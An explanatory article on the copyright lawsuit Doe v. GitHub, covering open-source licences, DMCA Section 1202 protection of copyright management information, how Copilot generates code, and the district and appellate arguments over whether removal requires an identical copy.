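# Doe v. GitHub: the Ninth Circuit's 2026 ruling on Copilot and copyright management information

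## What are open-source licences, copyright management information and Copilot?

*Doe v. GitHub* is a lawsuit in which five anonymous programmers challenge GitHub Copilot and Codex, AI tools that write computer code. The defendants are GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI, which developed Copilot with GitHub. On September 16, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, rejected one of the programmers' claims, that the tools unlawfully strip authors' names, copyright notices and licence terms from open-source code. Judge Eric Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, wrote for the three-judge panel that the tools, as the programmers described them, remove nothing because they create new works that never carried that information.

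### Permission on conditions

Copyright attaches to a program as soon as someone writes it. Publishing the code online does not, by default, give other people a general right to copy it into a product. An open-source licence is a standing offer from the copyright owner that lets anyone use, change and share the code without asking or paying, provided they meet certain conditions. Someone who ignores the conditions has gone beyond what the owner allowed and may face a claim for breach of contract, copyright infringement, or both.

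GitHub is the world's largest host for open-source software. Programmers keep their projects there in folders called repositories, many of them public, and much of the public code comes with an open-source licence. As Miller explains, one of the most common licence conditions is attribution, which requires any copy or derivative of the code to include a copy of the licence with the author's name and copyright notice.

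The MIT License is 171 words long, according to the commentary *The MIT License, Line by Line* (2016). It lets anyone use, modify, publish and even sell the software, and it disclaims any warranty. Almost its only condition is that the copyright notice and the permission text must appear in "all copies or substantial portions of the Software". The phrase "substantial portions" leaves some room for argument. Someone who copies a whole file plainly must include the notice, but someone who copies three lines may not have to, and the licence doesn't specify how many lines trigger the duty.

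Programmers usually put the full licence in a separate file and a short header at the top of each source file. An invented example:

```
# csv_tidy.py
# Copyright (c) 2021 Ana Example
# SPDX-License-Identifier: MIT
# See the LICENSE file for the full terms.

def drop_blank_rows(rows):
    return [r for r in rows if any(r)]
```

The third line uses the licence's short name from SPDX's *MIT License*, an entry in a catalogue of standard licence names that both people and software can read. Nearly everything above the function is copyright management information (CMI), the legal term for information that accompanies a work and identifies the work, its author, its owner or the terms for using it.

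| Part of the file | Is it CMI? |
|---|---|
| `csv_tidy.py` | Yes, as the title of the work |
| `Copyright (c) 2021 Ana Example` | Yes, as a copyright notice naming the author and owner |
| `SPDX-License-Identifier: MIT` | Yes, as a symbol that refers to the terms of use |
| `See the LICENSE file...` | Yes, as a pointer to the terms of use |
| The function `drop_blank_rows` | No, this is the work itself |

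Licences like MIT are "permissive". A company can build Ana Example's function into a product and keep the product's own code secret, as long as it includes the notice. The preamble of the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007), or GPL, describes it as a "copyleft" licence, meant to keep every version of a program free to share and change. The GPL also requires the notices to stay, but it adds a share-alike duty. Anyone who distributes a program built on GPL code must offer the whole program under the GPL and make its source code available.

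The effect of a missing notice depends on the licence. When MIT code circulates without its header, the author mainly loses credit. With GPL code, the next user also has no way to learn of the share-alike duty and may put the code into a closed product in good faith.

### What Section 1202 forbids

Congress gave CMI its own legal protection in 1998, in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The provision is Section 1202 of title 17 of the US Code, the copyright title. (The summary that court staff attached to the 2026 opinion cites title 18, which contains the federal criminal law. That is a slip, and the opinion itself has the right number.)

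Section 1202(c), as published in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, defines copyright management information to include a work's title, the names of its author and copyright owner, the contents of a copyright notice, the terms and conditions for use, and numbers, symbols or links that refer to any of these. It excludes personal information about the user of a work. The information must be "conveyed in connection with" copies, performances or displays of the work, a phrase that seems broad enough to cover a licence file beside the code as well as a comment inside it.

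Section 1202(b) then forbids three kinds of conduct, each only when it happens without the authority of the copyright owner or the law:

- under (b)(1), intentionally removing or altering CMI;
- under (b)(2), distributing CMI, or importing it for distribution, while knowing that someone has removed or altered it without authority;
- under (b)(3), distributing, importing for distribution or publicly performing works or copies of works, while knowing that someone has removed or altered their CMI without authority.

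A plaintiff must also prove two things about the defendant's state of mind. First, the defendant must have removed the CMI intentionally or known that someone had removed it. Second, the defendant must have known, or in a civil case at least had reasonable grounds to know, that the act would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" copyright infringement. A picture editor who accidentally crops out a photographer's credit does not meet the first requirement. An editor who crops it out on purpose to fit a page, with no reason to expect that anyone will infringe as a result, meets the first requirement but not the second.

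The Ninth Circuit enforced the second part in a case about photographs of houses. Judge Marsha Berzon (2018), in *Stevens v. CoreLogic*, considered a claim by two professional photographers whose pictures estate agents had uploaded to property databases. CoreLogic's software saved a smaller copy of each picture and deleted the original. The software used ready-made image code that could not read or write one common kind of metadata (hidden data that accompanies a picture), which can include the photographer's name and copyright terms. The smaller copies therefore lacked that metadata.

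The photographers argued that the loss of CMI removed one way to identify infringing copies. Berzon replied that this is true whenever anyone removes CMI, and that if it were enough, the statute's words about infringement would have no effect. She required an "affirmative showing", for example through a past "pattern of conduct", that the defendant was aware of the probable future impact of its actions. The panel later inserted "or had reasonable grounds to be aware", according to the docket entry in Justia's *Robert Stevens, et al v. Corelogic, Inc*. The addition brought the test into line with the statute's wording for civil cases.

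The photographers had to show that infringement was likely, not that it had already happened, and their own testimony defeated their claim. One said that before the lawsuit he had never looked at the metadata for any photograph in such a database. The other had not realised that metadata could be retrieved from a picture on the internet. The court added that anyone who wanted to use a photograph undetected could remove the metadata without CoreLogic's help.

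Berzon found support in the history of the provision, which Congress passed to carry out two 1996 treaties. An early draft of the treaty language would have outlawed any knowing, unauthorised removal of this information. Delegates asked for a link to infringement, and the drafters added one. *Stevens* mainly settled questions about the defendant's state of mind. Because the photographers lost on that ground, the court never decided whether software that drops metadata as a side effect removes it "intentionally".

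### How this differs from copyright infringement

Ordinary copyright infringement means copying, adapting or distributing protected expression without permission. Good faith is generally no defense, though it can lower the damages. Section 1202 covers the copyright management information attached to a work, and liability under it depends on the defendant's state of mind.

Larissa Bersh points out in *Beyond Infringement* (*Stanford Law Review*, 2026) that copyright infringement and a violation of Section 1202 can each occur without the other. A website that posts a whole photograph without permission but keeps the photographer's credit may infringe copyright and still comply with Section 1202. A user who has a licence to copy the photograph but removes the credit may violate Section 1202 without infringing copyright. This is why the programmers could sue over Copilot under Section 1202 without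 alleging infringement.

Courts disagree about whether a defendant can violate Section 1202 when the copying is fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Bersh cites *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms*, in which a California federal court held in 2025 that fair use rules out a violation. A New Jersey federal court had held in 2015 that it does not, since a defendant whose own use is fair might still have intended to help an infringement. The disagreement matters greatly to AI developers, many of whom defend their training as fair use, because the DMCA sets damages of at least $2,500 for each violation.

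People who wanted the Copilot claim to fail disagree about how broad the statute is. Joe Mullin's *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (2026) calls Section 1202 a "narrow provision" that the programmers tried to stretch. He wrote it for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case. Bersh, who wrote before the ruling, thinks the provision's text is too broad. She argues that courts have applied the intent requirement so lightly that it hardly limits liability, and that judges should therefore narrow the law in AI cases. *Stevens* is some evidence against her on intent, at least in the Ninth Circuit, though the plaintiffs in that case had almost no evidence of intent.

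### How a code model completes a prompt

Copilot and Codex rely on large language models, programs that pick up statistical patterns from text and use them to produce more text. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, summarised the case for a judges' forum in 2024 and described machine learning as a method by which a program studies extensive "training data" and then draws on it to create an output on request. For a model that writes code, the training goes roughly like this:

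1. Developers collect a very large body of code. For Copilot this meant billions of lines, including, according to the complaint, code from "all available public GitHub repositories".
2. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are short fragments such as the word `return`, a bracket or part of a variable's name.
3. The model takes in a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. At the start these are little better than random guesses.
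4. The training software checks the guess against the token that really came next. If the model gave that token probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, known as weights, so that the penalty would be slightly smaller next time, and moves on.

After enough repetitions, the weights reflect many regularities of code, such as which brackets close which, how people tend to name a loop counter, and what a function with a certain name usually does.

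When a programmer types `def is_even(n):`, the tool sends this line to the model as a prompt, often with some of the surrounding code. The model calculates probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one, often the most likely one, which here is probably `return`. The software adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats, adding `n`, `%`, `2` and so on, until the function reads `return n % 2 == 0` and the model produces a signal to stop. The complaint, as quoted by Miller, calls the result the "most statistically likely completion, based on the examples it reviewed in training".

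The model does not open a training file and copy from it during this loop, although its weights can hold enough of some passages to reproduce them word for word. The loop also suggests why a completion usually lacks a copyright notice. Notices sit at the top of files, and halfway through a function the most likely next token is more of the function. A model can write a notice if the prompt looks like the start of a file, but Bersh argues that this is typically a guess at the text that tends to appear there, rather than a record of where the code originated.

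OpenAI first used the name "Codex" in 2021 for a language model trained on code, and a modified version of that model powered the original Copilot. In 2025 the company gave the same name to a coding agent, a tool that carries out whole programming tasks with little supervision. The opinion conflates the two by describing Codex as a tool that "works autonomously" to draft code and, in the next sentence, as the basis for Copilot. The programmers sued in 2022, so their case began with the 2021 model. The confusion matters little because the court treated Copilot and Codex as alike in every respect relevant to the case and used "Copilot" for both.

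### What a court decides on a motion to dismiss

The programmers lost this claim before any court had weighed evidence on it. A defendant in a US federal court can respond to a complaint with a motion to dismiss for failure to state a claim, under Rule 12(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The judge then takes the facts in the complaint as true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and decides whether those facts plausibly amount to a violation of the law. If they do not, the judge dismisses the claim, and it ends there unless the plaintiff can repair it with an amended complaint. *Stevens* ended later, at summary judgment, where the photographers had to produce evidence and could not.

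The rule about accepting facts does not extend to legal labels. For the purposes of the motion, the judges accept the complaint's allegation that Copilot produced certain lines without a copyright notice, but they decide for themselves whether this counts as "removing" the notice under Section 1202, because that is a question of law. The Ninth Circuit therefore made no finding about how often Copilot copies code. It held that even if the tool sometimes produces "essentially verbatim" copies of the programmers' work without the notices, as the complaint alleges, Section 1202(b) does not forbid this.

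## What did the programmers claim, and how did the district court narrow the case?

Two programmers, J. Doe 1 and J. Doe 2, sued on November 3, 2022, in the federal trial court for the Northern District of California. A week later, the same lawyers filed a similar complaint for two more programmers (Joseph Saveri Law Firm, 2022). The court joined the two suits, and both sides agreed to proceed on the second complaint. In this proposed class action, the four programmers wanted to represent everyone in the United States who had kept code in a public GitHub repository since 2015 under one of the thirteen licences that GitHub suggests to its users. Eleven of these licences require attribution, a copyright notice and the licence text.

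The complaint had twelve counts. By June 2024 Judge Jon Tigar had left only two in place, both for breach of contract and one in a reworked form.

| Count in the 2022 complaint | What Tigar did with it |
|---|---|
| Violation of the DMCA | Kept the main part, Section 1202(b)(1) and (b)(3), in May 2023; dismissed it in January 2024, and for good in June 2024 |
| Breach of open-source licences | Kept it throughout |
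| Breach of GitHub's privacy policy and terms of service | Dismissed it in May 2023; a reworked version, about selling code, is still in the case |
| Interference with contracts | Dismissed it in May 2023, and two reworked versions for good in January 2024 |
| Unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at someone's expense) | Dismissed it in May 2023, and for good in January 2024 |
| Negligence | Dismissed it in May 2023, and for good in January 2024 |
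| Unfair competition | Dismissed it in May 2023, and most of a reworked version for good in January 2024 |
| Fraud; false designation of origin; violation of California's consumer privacy law | Dismissed all three in May 2023; the programmers did not bring them back |
| Civil conspiracy; declaratory relief | Dismissed both for good in May 2023 |

### Why not copyright infringement?

None of the twelve counts alleges copyright infringement, an omission that GitHub and Microsoft's *Response to Petition for Permission to Appeal Order* (2024) calls "one of the great oddities of this case". The programmers did not explain this choice in their *First Amended Complaint* (Joseph Saveri Law Firm, 2023). They came closest in a passage about fair use, which GitHub's former chief executive had publicly cited to justify training on public code. They argued that fair use is a defence only to infringement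 and so "cannot be used to avoid liability here".

The programmers probably left out an infringement claim to keep fair use out of the case, but this is an inference. If that was their plan, the later ruling in *Kadrey* showed it was riskier than it looked.

Registration may have been another reason. The owner of a US work normally has to register it with the Copyright Office before suing for infringement, and many open-source programmers never do. Most courts don't require registration for a claim under Section 1202.

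The DMCA allows damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation, without proof of actual loss. Copilot had 1.2 million users in June 2022. The programmers assumed that 1% of them had received licensed code just once, and counted three violations each time, for the missing attribution, notice and licence. That makes 36,000 violations, or $90 million to $900 million in damages. They called this an extreme underestimate, but the 1% is their own assumption about users. GitHub's published figure of about 1% is the share of suggestions that may contain a snippet longer than about 150 characters that matches training code.

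### The first ruling, May 2023

Tigar ruled on the first motions to dismiss on May 11, 2023 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss*, 2023). He began with standing, the requirement that plaintiffs show an injury of their own. The programmers had given several examples of Copilot reproducing licensed code, but other people had written all of it, so Tigar ruled that they could not seek damages for past harm. They could still seek an injunction, a court order to stop future harm. Copilot had trained on all public repositories and GitHub itself had reported the 1% figure, which in his view created a "substantial risk" that Copilot would output their code at some point.

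The companies also wanted the programmers to use their real names. Before the second complaint, the programmers' lawyers had received emails wishing death on them over the lawsuit. GitHub and Microsoft replied that nasty messages are a fact of life in an era of internet trolls. Tigar thought these private emails went beyond trolling. Since the companies already knew the names under a confidentiality order, he let the programmers stay anonymous for now.

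On Section 1202(b), GitHub and Microsoft argued that the law covers active removal of CMI, whereas the programmers had alleged only "passive non-inclusion" by a neutral tool. Tigar answered that this "semantic distinction is not meaningful". He relied on the programmers' account of how Copilot had changed. Early versions sometimes produced licence text, and GitHub reported that Copilot once suggested starting an empty file with the GPL, which had appeared more than 700,000 times during its training. Later versions mostly stopped doing this. GitHub said this was because Copilot now needed a minimum amount of content in a file. The programmers said the companies had altered the tool so that it would no longer reproduce CMI, and at this stage Tigar had to read the facts in their favour. He found it reasonable to infer that the companies had designed the tools to remove CMI from any licensed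 code they reproduced. In 2026, the Ninth Circuit based its ruling on much the same distinction that Tigar rejected here.

The companies also cited *Stevens* to argue that the programmers had not shown the required state of mind. Tigar responded that *Stevens* was a summary judgment case, and that at the complaint stage it was enough that GitHub knew the training code routinely carried CMI and regularly handled takedown requests for infringing code. He dismissed the part of the claim under (b)(2), about distributing altered CMI, because the programmers gave no specific facts about inaccurate notices.

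The licence claim also survived. The programmers had attached the licences and named the three duties they said Copilot's output breached, which was enough detail for a contract claim.

Tigar also dismissed several claims that the programmers did not defend in their reply, where they asked only for a chance to rewrite them. These were the claims for fraud, interference with contracts, false designation of origin and breach of the privacy statute, and a claim under Section 1202(a), which forbids false CMI. Their privacy claims also failed because they never identified the personal information that Copilot had supposedly exposed. Tigar let the programmers amend every dismissed claim except conspiracy and declaratory relief. He dismissed those two with prejudice, meaning that the programmers could not bring them again, because neither is a claim in its own right.

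### The programmers test Copilot on their own code

On June 8, 2023, the programmers filed the amended complaint, with eight counts and a fifth plaintiff, J. Doe 5. They kept their general examples, including an eleven-line function that tests whether a number is prime. As printed in the complaint, Copilot's version is identical to the one in a programming textbook. Both check every possible divisor below the number, although stopping at the square root would be enough. The programmers treated this shared inefficiency as a sign of copying, but they also wrote that beginners often make the same mistake, which weakens the example a good deal.

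The new examples mattered more because they involved code by Does 1, 2 and 5. The programmers typed part of their own published code into an editor and recorded what Copilot suggested next. Their lawyers blacked out the code in the public version of the complaint to protect the programmers' identities, but the surrounding description shows roughly how close each match was. The tests mentioned below are short pieces of code that check whether other code works.

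| Author and licence | Prompt | Copilot's suggestion | Alleged difference from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doe 2, GPL version 3 | The first few lines of the code, including the function's name | "Essentially verbatim" copy | A few cosmetic differences in wording |
| Doe 1, MIT | Blacked out | Modified copy, with the author's comments almost word for word | Different code for the same algorithm, with some mistakes added |
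| Doe 5, MIT, first file | One complete test and the name of the second | The second test | One variation, with no effect on how the code works |
| Doe 5, first file, continued | The same, with the name of the third test added | The third test | Two variations, also with no effect |
| Doe 5, MIT, second file | One complete test and the name of the second | The second test | None |
| Doe 5, second file, continued | The same, with Copilot's suggestion accepted and the name of the third test added | The third test | Line breaks only |

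The programmers added that the arrangement of Doe 2's code appears in only one place on GitHub. They also said that certain elements of Doe 1's code appear in no other source file there, so Copilot could have got them only from Doe 1. If so, this is decent evidence that the model had learned from these files. We can't infer from it how often an ordinary user would see the same output, since few people would begin by typing the opening lines of a stranger's program.

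An invented example, using the function from Ana Example's file, shows what a cosmetic difference can look like:

```
# Original
def drop_blank_rows(rows):
    return [r for r in rows if any(r)]

# Suggestion
def drop_blank_rows(rows):
    return [row for row in rows if any(row)]
```

The two versions do exactly the same thing, and the only change is the name of a variable.

The programmers expected the companies to rely on such differences, so they addressed them in advance. They pointed out that open-source licences require attribution for modified copies as well as exact ones. They wrote that Copilot's output is "often a verbatim copy, even more often it is a modification", and counted the modifications as a further "enormous set" of licence breaches and DMCA violations. They also alleged, "on information and belief" and without direct evidence, that GitHub had tuned Copilot's "temperature",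 a setting that controls how much a model varies its output, to produce small cosmetic changes as often as possible. This would let GitHub deliver working copies while reporting that only 1% of suggestions matched.

### The second ruling, January 2024

The statement about modifications helped the contract claim but defeated the DMCA claim. Tigar's second ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), is dated January 3, and a redacted version became public on January 22. It addressed an argument he had left unresolved the previous May, that Section 1202(b) applies only when someone removes CMI from an identical copy of a work. He agreed with the companies that this identicality requirement exists, following several trial courts in the Ninth Circuit, though others had rejected it.

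Tigar then quoted the programmers' statement against them. Their examples used similar language, describing output as a "modified format", a "variation" or functionally equivalent. The companies argued that the programmers' own descriptions defeated their claim, and Tigar agreed. He doubted that new facts could save the claim but allowed one more attempt "out of abundance of caution".

This reading was rather hard on the programmers. The same sentence says that output is "often" verbatim, and they alleged that one suggestion, the second test in Doe 5's second file, was an exact copy. Tigar mentioned that allegation in his summary of the facts but did not explain why it was not enough. He may have thought that one test from a file is not a copy of the whole work. The programmers had also made the point less clear by introducing that set of examples as "multiple modified copies".

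The new examples gave Does 1, 2 and 5 standing to seek damages. The companies objected that the programmers had manufactured the injury by typing in their own code, but Tigar ruled that an injury can count even if the plaintiff incurs it willingly. Does 3 and 4 still had no example of Copilot outputting their code, so they could seek only an injunction.

The programmers' other big loss in January was a group of state-law claims. Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts, or displaces, a state-law claim that concerns the kind of work copyright covers and asserts a right equivalent to one of copyright's own, such as the right to copy, adapt or distribute. A claim can avoid preemption if it has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. Computer code is plainly the kind of work copyright covers, so the question was whether the programmers' claims asserted equivalent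 rights.

- **Interference with prospective economic relations.** The programmers said that authors gain users, bug reports and sometimes paid work when people find their code, and that Copilot cut off these relationships by supplying code without its licence. Tigar saw this as a claim to control copying and distribution.
- **Unjust enrichment.** In 2023 the programmers had based this claim on Copilot's output and lost. They now based it on training. They relied on *Altera v. Clear Logic*, in which the Ninth Circuit allowed state-law claims against a chip maker that used files produced by a rival's licensed software. Tigar answered that *Altera* was about using a program's end product, while this claim was mainly about reproducing code to prepare derivative works.
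- **Negligence.** The programmers alleged a duty of care in how the companies built the tools. Tigar ruled that this only relabelled a claim for copyright infringement.
- **Unfair competition.** This fell to the extent that it depended on the other three.

Tigar dismissed all of these claims with prejudice. They too closely resembled copyright infringement, which the programmers had chosen not to claim. Preemption did not affect the two contract claims, which the companies had not asked him to dismiss in this round.

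### The third ruling, June 2024

The programmers filed a second amended complaint early in 2024 and asked Tigar to reconsider his January ruling, which he declined to do. The new complaint had three counts. It repeated the examples from Does 1, 2 and 5, kept the statement about modifications, and added two arguments that exact copying was likely.

The first argument was about a filter that GitHub introduced in July 2022. When a user turns it on, Copilot compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with public code on GitHub, and hides any match or near match. The programmers argued that GitHub would not need such a filter unless Copilot could produce exact copies. In the first amended complaint, they had called the same filter "essentially worthless" because it did nothing about modified copies. The second argument relied on a study of how language models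 memorise their training data.

Neither persuaded Tigar. In his *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, June 24, 2024), he reasoned that the existence of a filter does not make Copilot any more likely to output these programmers' code, and that any matches might be short, common boilerplate. He gave the study little weight because it did not concern their code. He also accepted that the complaint did not contain "even a single example" of an identical copy, again without discussing Doe 5's second test. This time he dismissed the Section 1202(b) claim with prejudice.

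Tigar allowed the claim for breach of open-source licences to proceed. OpenAI had argued that breaking an attribution condition gives rise to a copyright claim, not a contract claim, but Tigar held that the owner may choose between the two. However, he ruled out a share of the companies' profits and punitive damages as remedies for a breach. That could limit what the programmers recover, because people who give their code away may struggle to prove an ordinary financial loss.

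The ruling became public in July, after the parties agreed that it needed no redactions. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024) reported that Tigar had applied "Ninth Circuit law". That is a little misleading, because he relied on decisions by trial courts within the circuit and later noted that he knew of no appeals court that had ruled on the question.

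### An appeal before the end of the case

A party in a US federal court normally has to wait for a final decision before it can appeal. In this case, that could have meant litigating the contract claims for years first. Section 1292(b) of title 28 of the US Code allows an earlier appeal, called an interlocutory appeal, but both the trial judge and the appeals court must agree to it.

The programmers asked for permission to appeal immediately, and Tigar granted it on September 27, 2024, in the *Order Granting Motion to Certify Order for Interlocutory Appeal* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). The statute governing such appeals required him to find that his ruling involved a controlling question of law, that there was substantial ground for disagreement about it, and that an immediate appeal could end the case sooner. The question was whether Section 1202(b)(1)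 and (b)(3) contain an identicality requirement. This was purely a question of statutory interpretation, and the answer could revive what the programmers' lawyers called the "heart of their class case". To show disagreement, Tigar listed trial courts that had ruled each way. He also thought an answer would help in other cases.

He also paused the case in the district court. The parties had only begun to exchange evidence. If the Ninth Circuit revived the DMCA claim, they might have to repeat much of that work, along with expert testimony and the argument over whether the suit could be a class action. The companies did not claim that a pause would harm them.

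GitHub and Microsoft opposed the appeal, telling the Ninth Circuit in October 2024 that the petition was "an advisory opinion waiting to happen". They argued that the programmers lacked standing, that the trial courts mostly agreed with one another, with a few outliers, and that the claim would fail on other grounds whatever the court decided about identicality. They also noted that the Ninth Circuit often turns down such petitions, but the court accepted this one.

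The Ninth Circuit received only one of the three claims in the second amended complaint, the DMCA claim under Section 1202(b)(1) and (b)(3). The two contract claims stayed with Tigar. In the first, the programmers allege that all the defendants breached open-source licences because Copilot outputs licensed code without the required attribution, notices and licence text. The second is against GitHub alone. Under its terms of service, the rights users give GitHub do not include "the right to sell Your Content", and the programmers argue that GitHub sells their code when it charges a subscription for Copilot. GitHub did not ask Tigar to dismiss this claim in either of the 2024 rounds, so he has not ruled on whether charging for Copilot amounts to selling the code.

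## What is the identicality requirement, and what did each side ask the appeals court to do with it?

Under the identicality requirement that Tigar adopted, a person violates Section 1202(b) only if CMI is missing from an identical copy of the work. Someone who deletes the header from Ana Example's file and publishes the rest unchanged breaks the law, but someone who also renames a variable does not. Trial judges, not Congress, developed this rule over several years, and other trial judges refused to follow it.

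People also use "identicality requirement" for a milder idea. EFF (2025), the digital-rights group that Mullin writes for, described the rule as a theory that Section 1202 applies when someone removes CMI from an existing work, "not when it's simply missing from a new one". Under that version, the person who renames a variable is still liable, because the header was removed from an existing file. Much of the argument on appeal was about which of these ideas the trial courts had meant.

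### How the rule developed

The line of cases that Tigar followed starts in Hawaii in 2015 with *Frost-Tsuji Architects v. Highway Inn*, a dispute over building plans. According to OpenAI's appeal brief (2025), the evidence showed only that the defendants had plans "similar" but "not identical" to the architects'. The judge ruled for the defendants because no evidence showed that anyone had removed CMI from the architects' own plans.

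In 2020 a California judge turned this observation into something closer to a test in *Kirk Kara v. Western Stone*, a case about ring designs. The *Response Brief for Defendants-Appellees GitHub, Inc. and Microsoft Corporation* (2025) reprints the two photographs the judge relied on. One shows the plaintiff's ring with CMI engraved on the inside, and the other shows the defendant's ring with no engraving. The judge concluded that the defendant had not made identical copies and then removed the engraving, even if the designs were substantially similar.

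*Advanta-STAR v. Search Optics* (2023) involved written comparisons of cars. The plaintiff's examples suggested that the defendants had copied numerous paragraphs verbatim, which was enough for a copyright infringement claim, but the Section 1202(b) claim failed because the comparisons as a whole were not identical. Of these decisions, this one seems closest to applying the strict rule. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), authors complained that an AI model gave users derivative versions of their books without the CMI. The judge held that the law covers distributing the original works or copies of them, and that leaving CMI off a derivative work is not enough.

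The programmers' lawyers, Saveri, Young, Butterick and colleagues, challenged each case in this line of decisions in the *Appellants' Opening Brief* (2025). They argued that the *Frost-Tsuji* judge had used the words "not identical" in passing, that the *Kirk Kara* judge had misread earlier cases, and that later judges had followed *Kirk Kara* without looking at the statute. The last criticism is a little unfair to *Tremblay*, where the judge did quote the statute's words about "works" and "copies". The lawyers could also cite *Nimmer on Copyright*, a leading treatise that rejects these decisions.

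The companies preferred to trace the rule to cases in which the word "identical" hardly matters. In *Falkner v. General Motors* (2018), an artist had painted a mural across two walls of a parking garage and signed only one of them. A photographer photographed a Cadillac in front of the other wall. The judge held that the photographer did not remove the signature by choosing an angle that left it out. In *Faulkner Press v. Class Notes* (2010), a company sold packs of student notes that drew on a professor's electronic textbook. The CMI remained on the textbook's box and in its software, so the judge found that the company had not removed any of it.

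### Courts that refused to apply it

The programmers cited their own cases against the requirement. In *ADR International v. Institute for Supply Management* (2023), a Texas judge allowed a claim over copies with "only superficial alterations" because the Copyright Act's definition of "copies" does not require them to be identical. An Arizona judge reached the same result in *New Parent World v. True to Life Productions* (2024), reasoning that an identicality requirement would narrow the statute considerably and produce unreasonable results. In *Real World Media v. Daily Caller* (2024), a judge in Washington, DC, thought it would be odd if a defendant could escape liability by distributing 99% of a work instead of all of it.

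In an Illinois case, *GC2 v. International Game Technology* (2019), the defendants had received the plaintiff's digital artwork, edited it and published the result without the CMI. They argued that their edits had created a derivative work, so there was no longer an original to remove CMI from. The judge rejected this argument and noted that the supposed identicality rule came entirely from trial court opinions.

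The programmers also cited *Beijing Meishe v. TikTok* (2024), from Tigar's own district. The plaintiff alleged that TikTok had copied portions of its source code verbatim, and the judge refused to treat the lack of an identical copy as grounds for dismissing the claim. According to OpenAI, the judge left open whether the identicality requirement exists. If OpenAI is right, the decision shows some doubt about the rule but doesn't reject it.

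OpenAI said much the same about the other cases. The *Real World Media* judge had expressly declined to decide whether a derivative work or an independent recreation could violate Section 1202(b), and the *New Parent World* judge had declined to define the statute's reach more precisely. OpenAI seems to have the stronger argument on this point. The decisions are good authority that a few edits do not excuse someone who has removed CMI, but much weaker authority on a defendant who generates similar material and never adds CMI to it.

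### The programmers' case

The programmers based their argument on the absence of the word "identical" from Section 1202(b). They argued that to remove something is to move it from the place it occupied, so a person who strips out an author's name breaks the law at that moment, whatever else the person changes. Section 1202(b)(3) forbids distributing "copies of works" whose CMI is missing, and courts had counted close imitations as copies long before Congress passed the DMCA. The programmers quoted Judge Learned Hand, who warned in 1930 that if copyright were limited to the literal text, "a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations".

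The programmers also argued that Congress says so when it wants to require exact copying. Section 1201, just before the section at issue, contains the phrase "identical copy", and other parts of the Copyright Act mention "exact copies" and "complete copies". Courts normally presume that such differences in wording are deliberate. The programmers added that the intent requirement is there to catch people who act on purpose, and that those people would gladly change one letter to avoid liability.

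Their examples of what the rule would allow were vivid:

- A publisher could strip the CMI from George Orwell's *1984* and change the full stop after the first sentence to an exclamation mark.
- A film studio could remove the CMI from *Star Wars* and put the opening text in a different typeface.
- A technology company could copy several million lines of a competitor's code and have an amateur rewrite one or two of them.

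All three would still face a claim for copyright infringement, but under the strict rule none would have violated Section 1202(b).

The programmers also relied on a 2024 draft of the Restatement of copyright law, a summary that the American Law Institute prepares for judges. The draft would treat a nearly identical work that lacks the original's CMI as removal, even if other changes make it a derivative work. But it calls the analysis "more complicated" when a defendant has created a new work that incorporates part of an old one. This caveat matters here because the companies said Copilot only creates new work.

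### What the companies argued instead

Neither set of defendants argued for the strict rule on appeal. GitHub and Microsoft called it a caricature of what Tigar had done, and OpenAI called it a straw man.

GitHub and Microsoft treated identicality as evidence of whether a defendant removed CMI. They argued that a defendant whose work matches the plaintiff's in everything except the CMI has almost certainly copied the whole work and removed the CMI, while a defendant whose work differs has probably made something new that never carried it. They suggested that if the judges worried about courts applying this too rigidly, the panel could call the lack of an identical copy a "weighty factor" and make an affirmative act of removal or alteration the test.

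GitHub and Microsoft based this test on the definition of CMI as information conveyed with "copies" of a work. In copyright law, a copy is a particular object that contains the work, such as a printed book or a digital file. The title, author's name and copyright notice in a *Twilight* novel belong to copies of that novel. Someone who writes fan fiction based on it may infringe the copyright, but has not removed CMI from the fan fiction, which never had any. They made the same argument about Copilot, which by the programmers' own account generates code from statistical patterns.

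OpenAI used two examples to argue that removing CMI doesn't depend on how similar the copy is to the original. Someone who draws a moustache on a portrait and strips off the artist's signature has removed CMI, even though the portrait has changed. Someone who photographs a painting in a gallery without including the label on the wall has removed nothing, even if the picture matches the painting perfectly. OpenAI also argued that, in ordinary English, a grandchild who is cut out of a will has been removed from it, but a niece who was never in it has not. It added that Congress could have forbidden people to omit CMI but chose the words "remove or alter" instead.

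Both sides cited the provision's history. OpenAI noted that no delegate at the 1996 treaty negotiations had suggested that new works would need other people's CMI, and that Singapore's delegation wanted to protect the creation of new multimedia works. The programmers relied on congressional reports that describe CMI as important to an efficient online market in copyrighted works. Neither the delegates nor Congress had in mind software that can reproduce its training material, so neither point settles much about it.

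OpenAI warned that a broad reading would add a Section 1202 claim to nearly every infringement case, because most works that infringe copyright don't carry the original author's CMI. It gave the example of Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams, who lost a lawsuit over similarities between their song "Blurred Lines" and one by Marvin Gaye. On a broad reading, they might also have owed damages for not crediting Gaye.

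GitHub and Microsoft also gave the judges a way to rule for them without deciding what "remove" means. They argued that the claim failed under *Stevens* because the programmers had not identified any use of Copilot's output that would infringe their copyright. Short pieces of functional code get only thin protection, and a Copilot user might have a fair use defence. The programmers replied that this would force them to prove actual infringement. Their reply overstates what GitHub and Microsoft were asking for, since both companies accepted that *Stevens* requires only likely future infringement.

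### What remained in dispute

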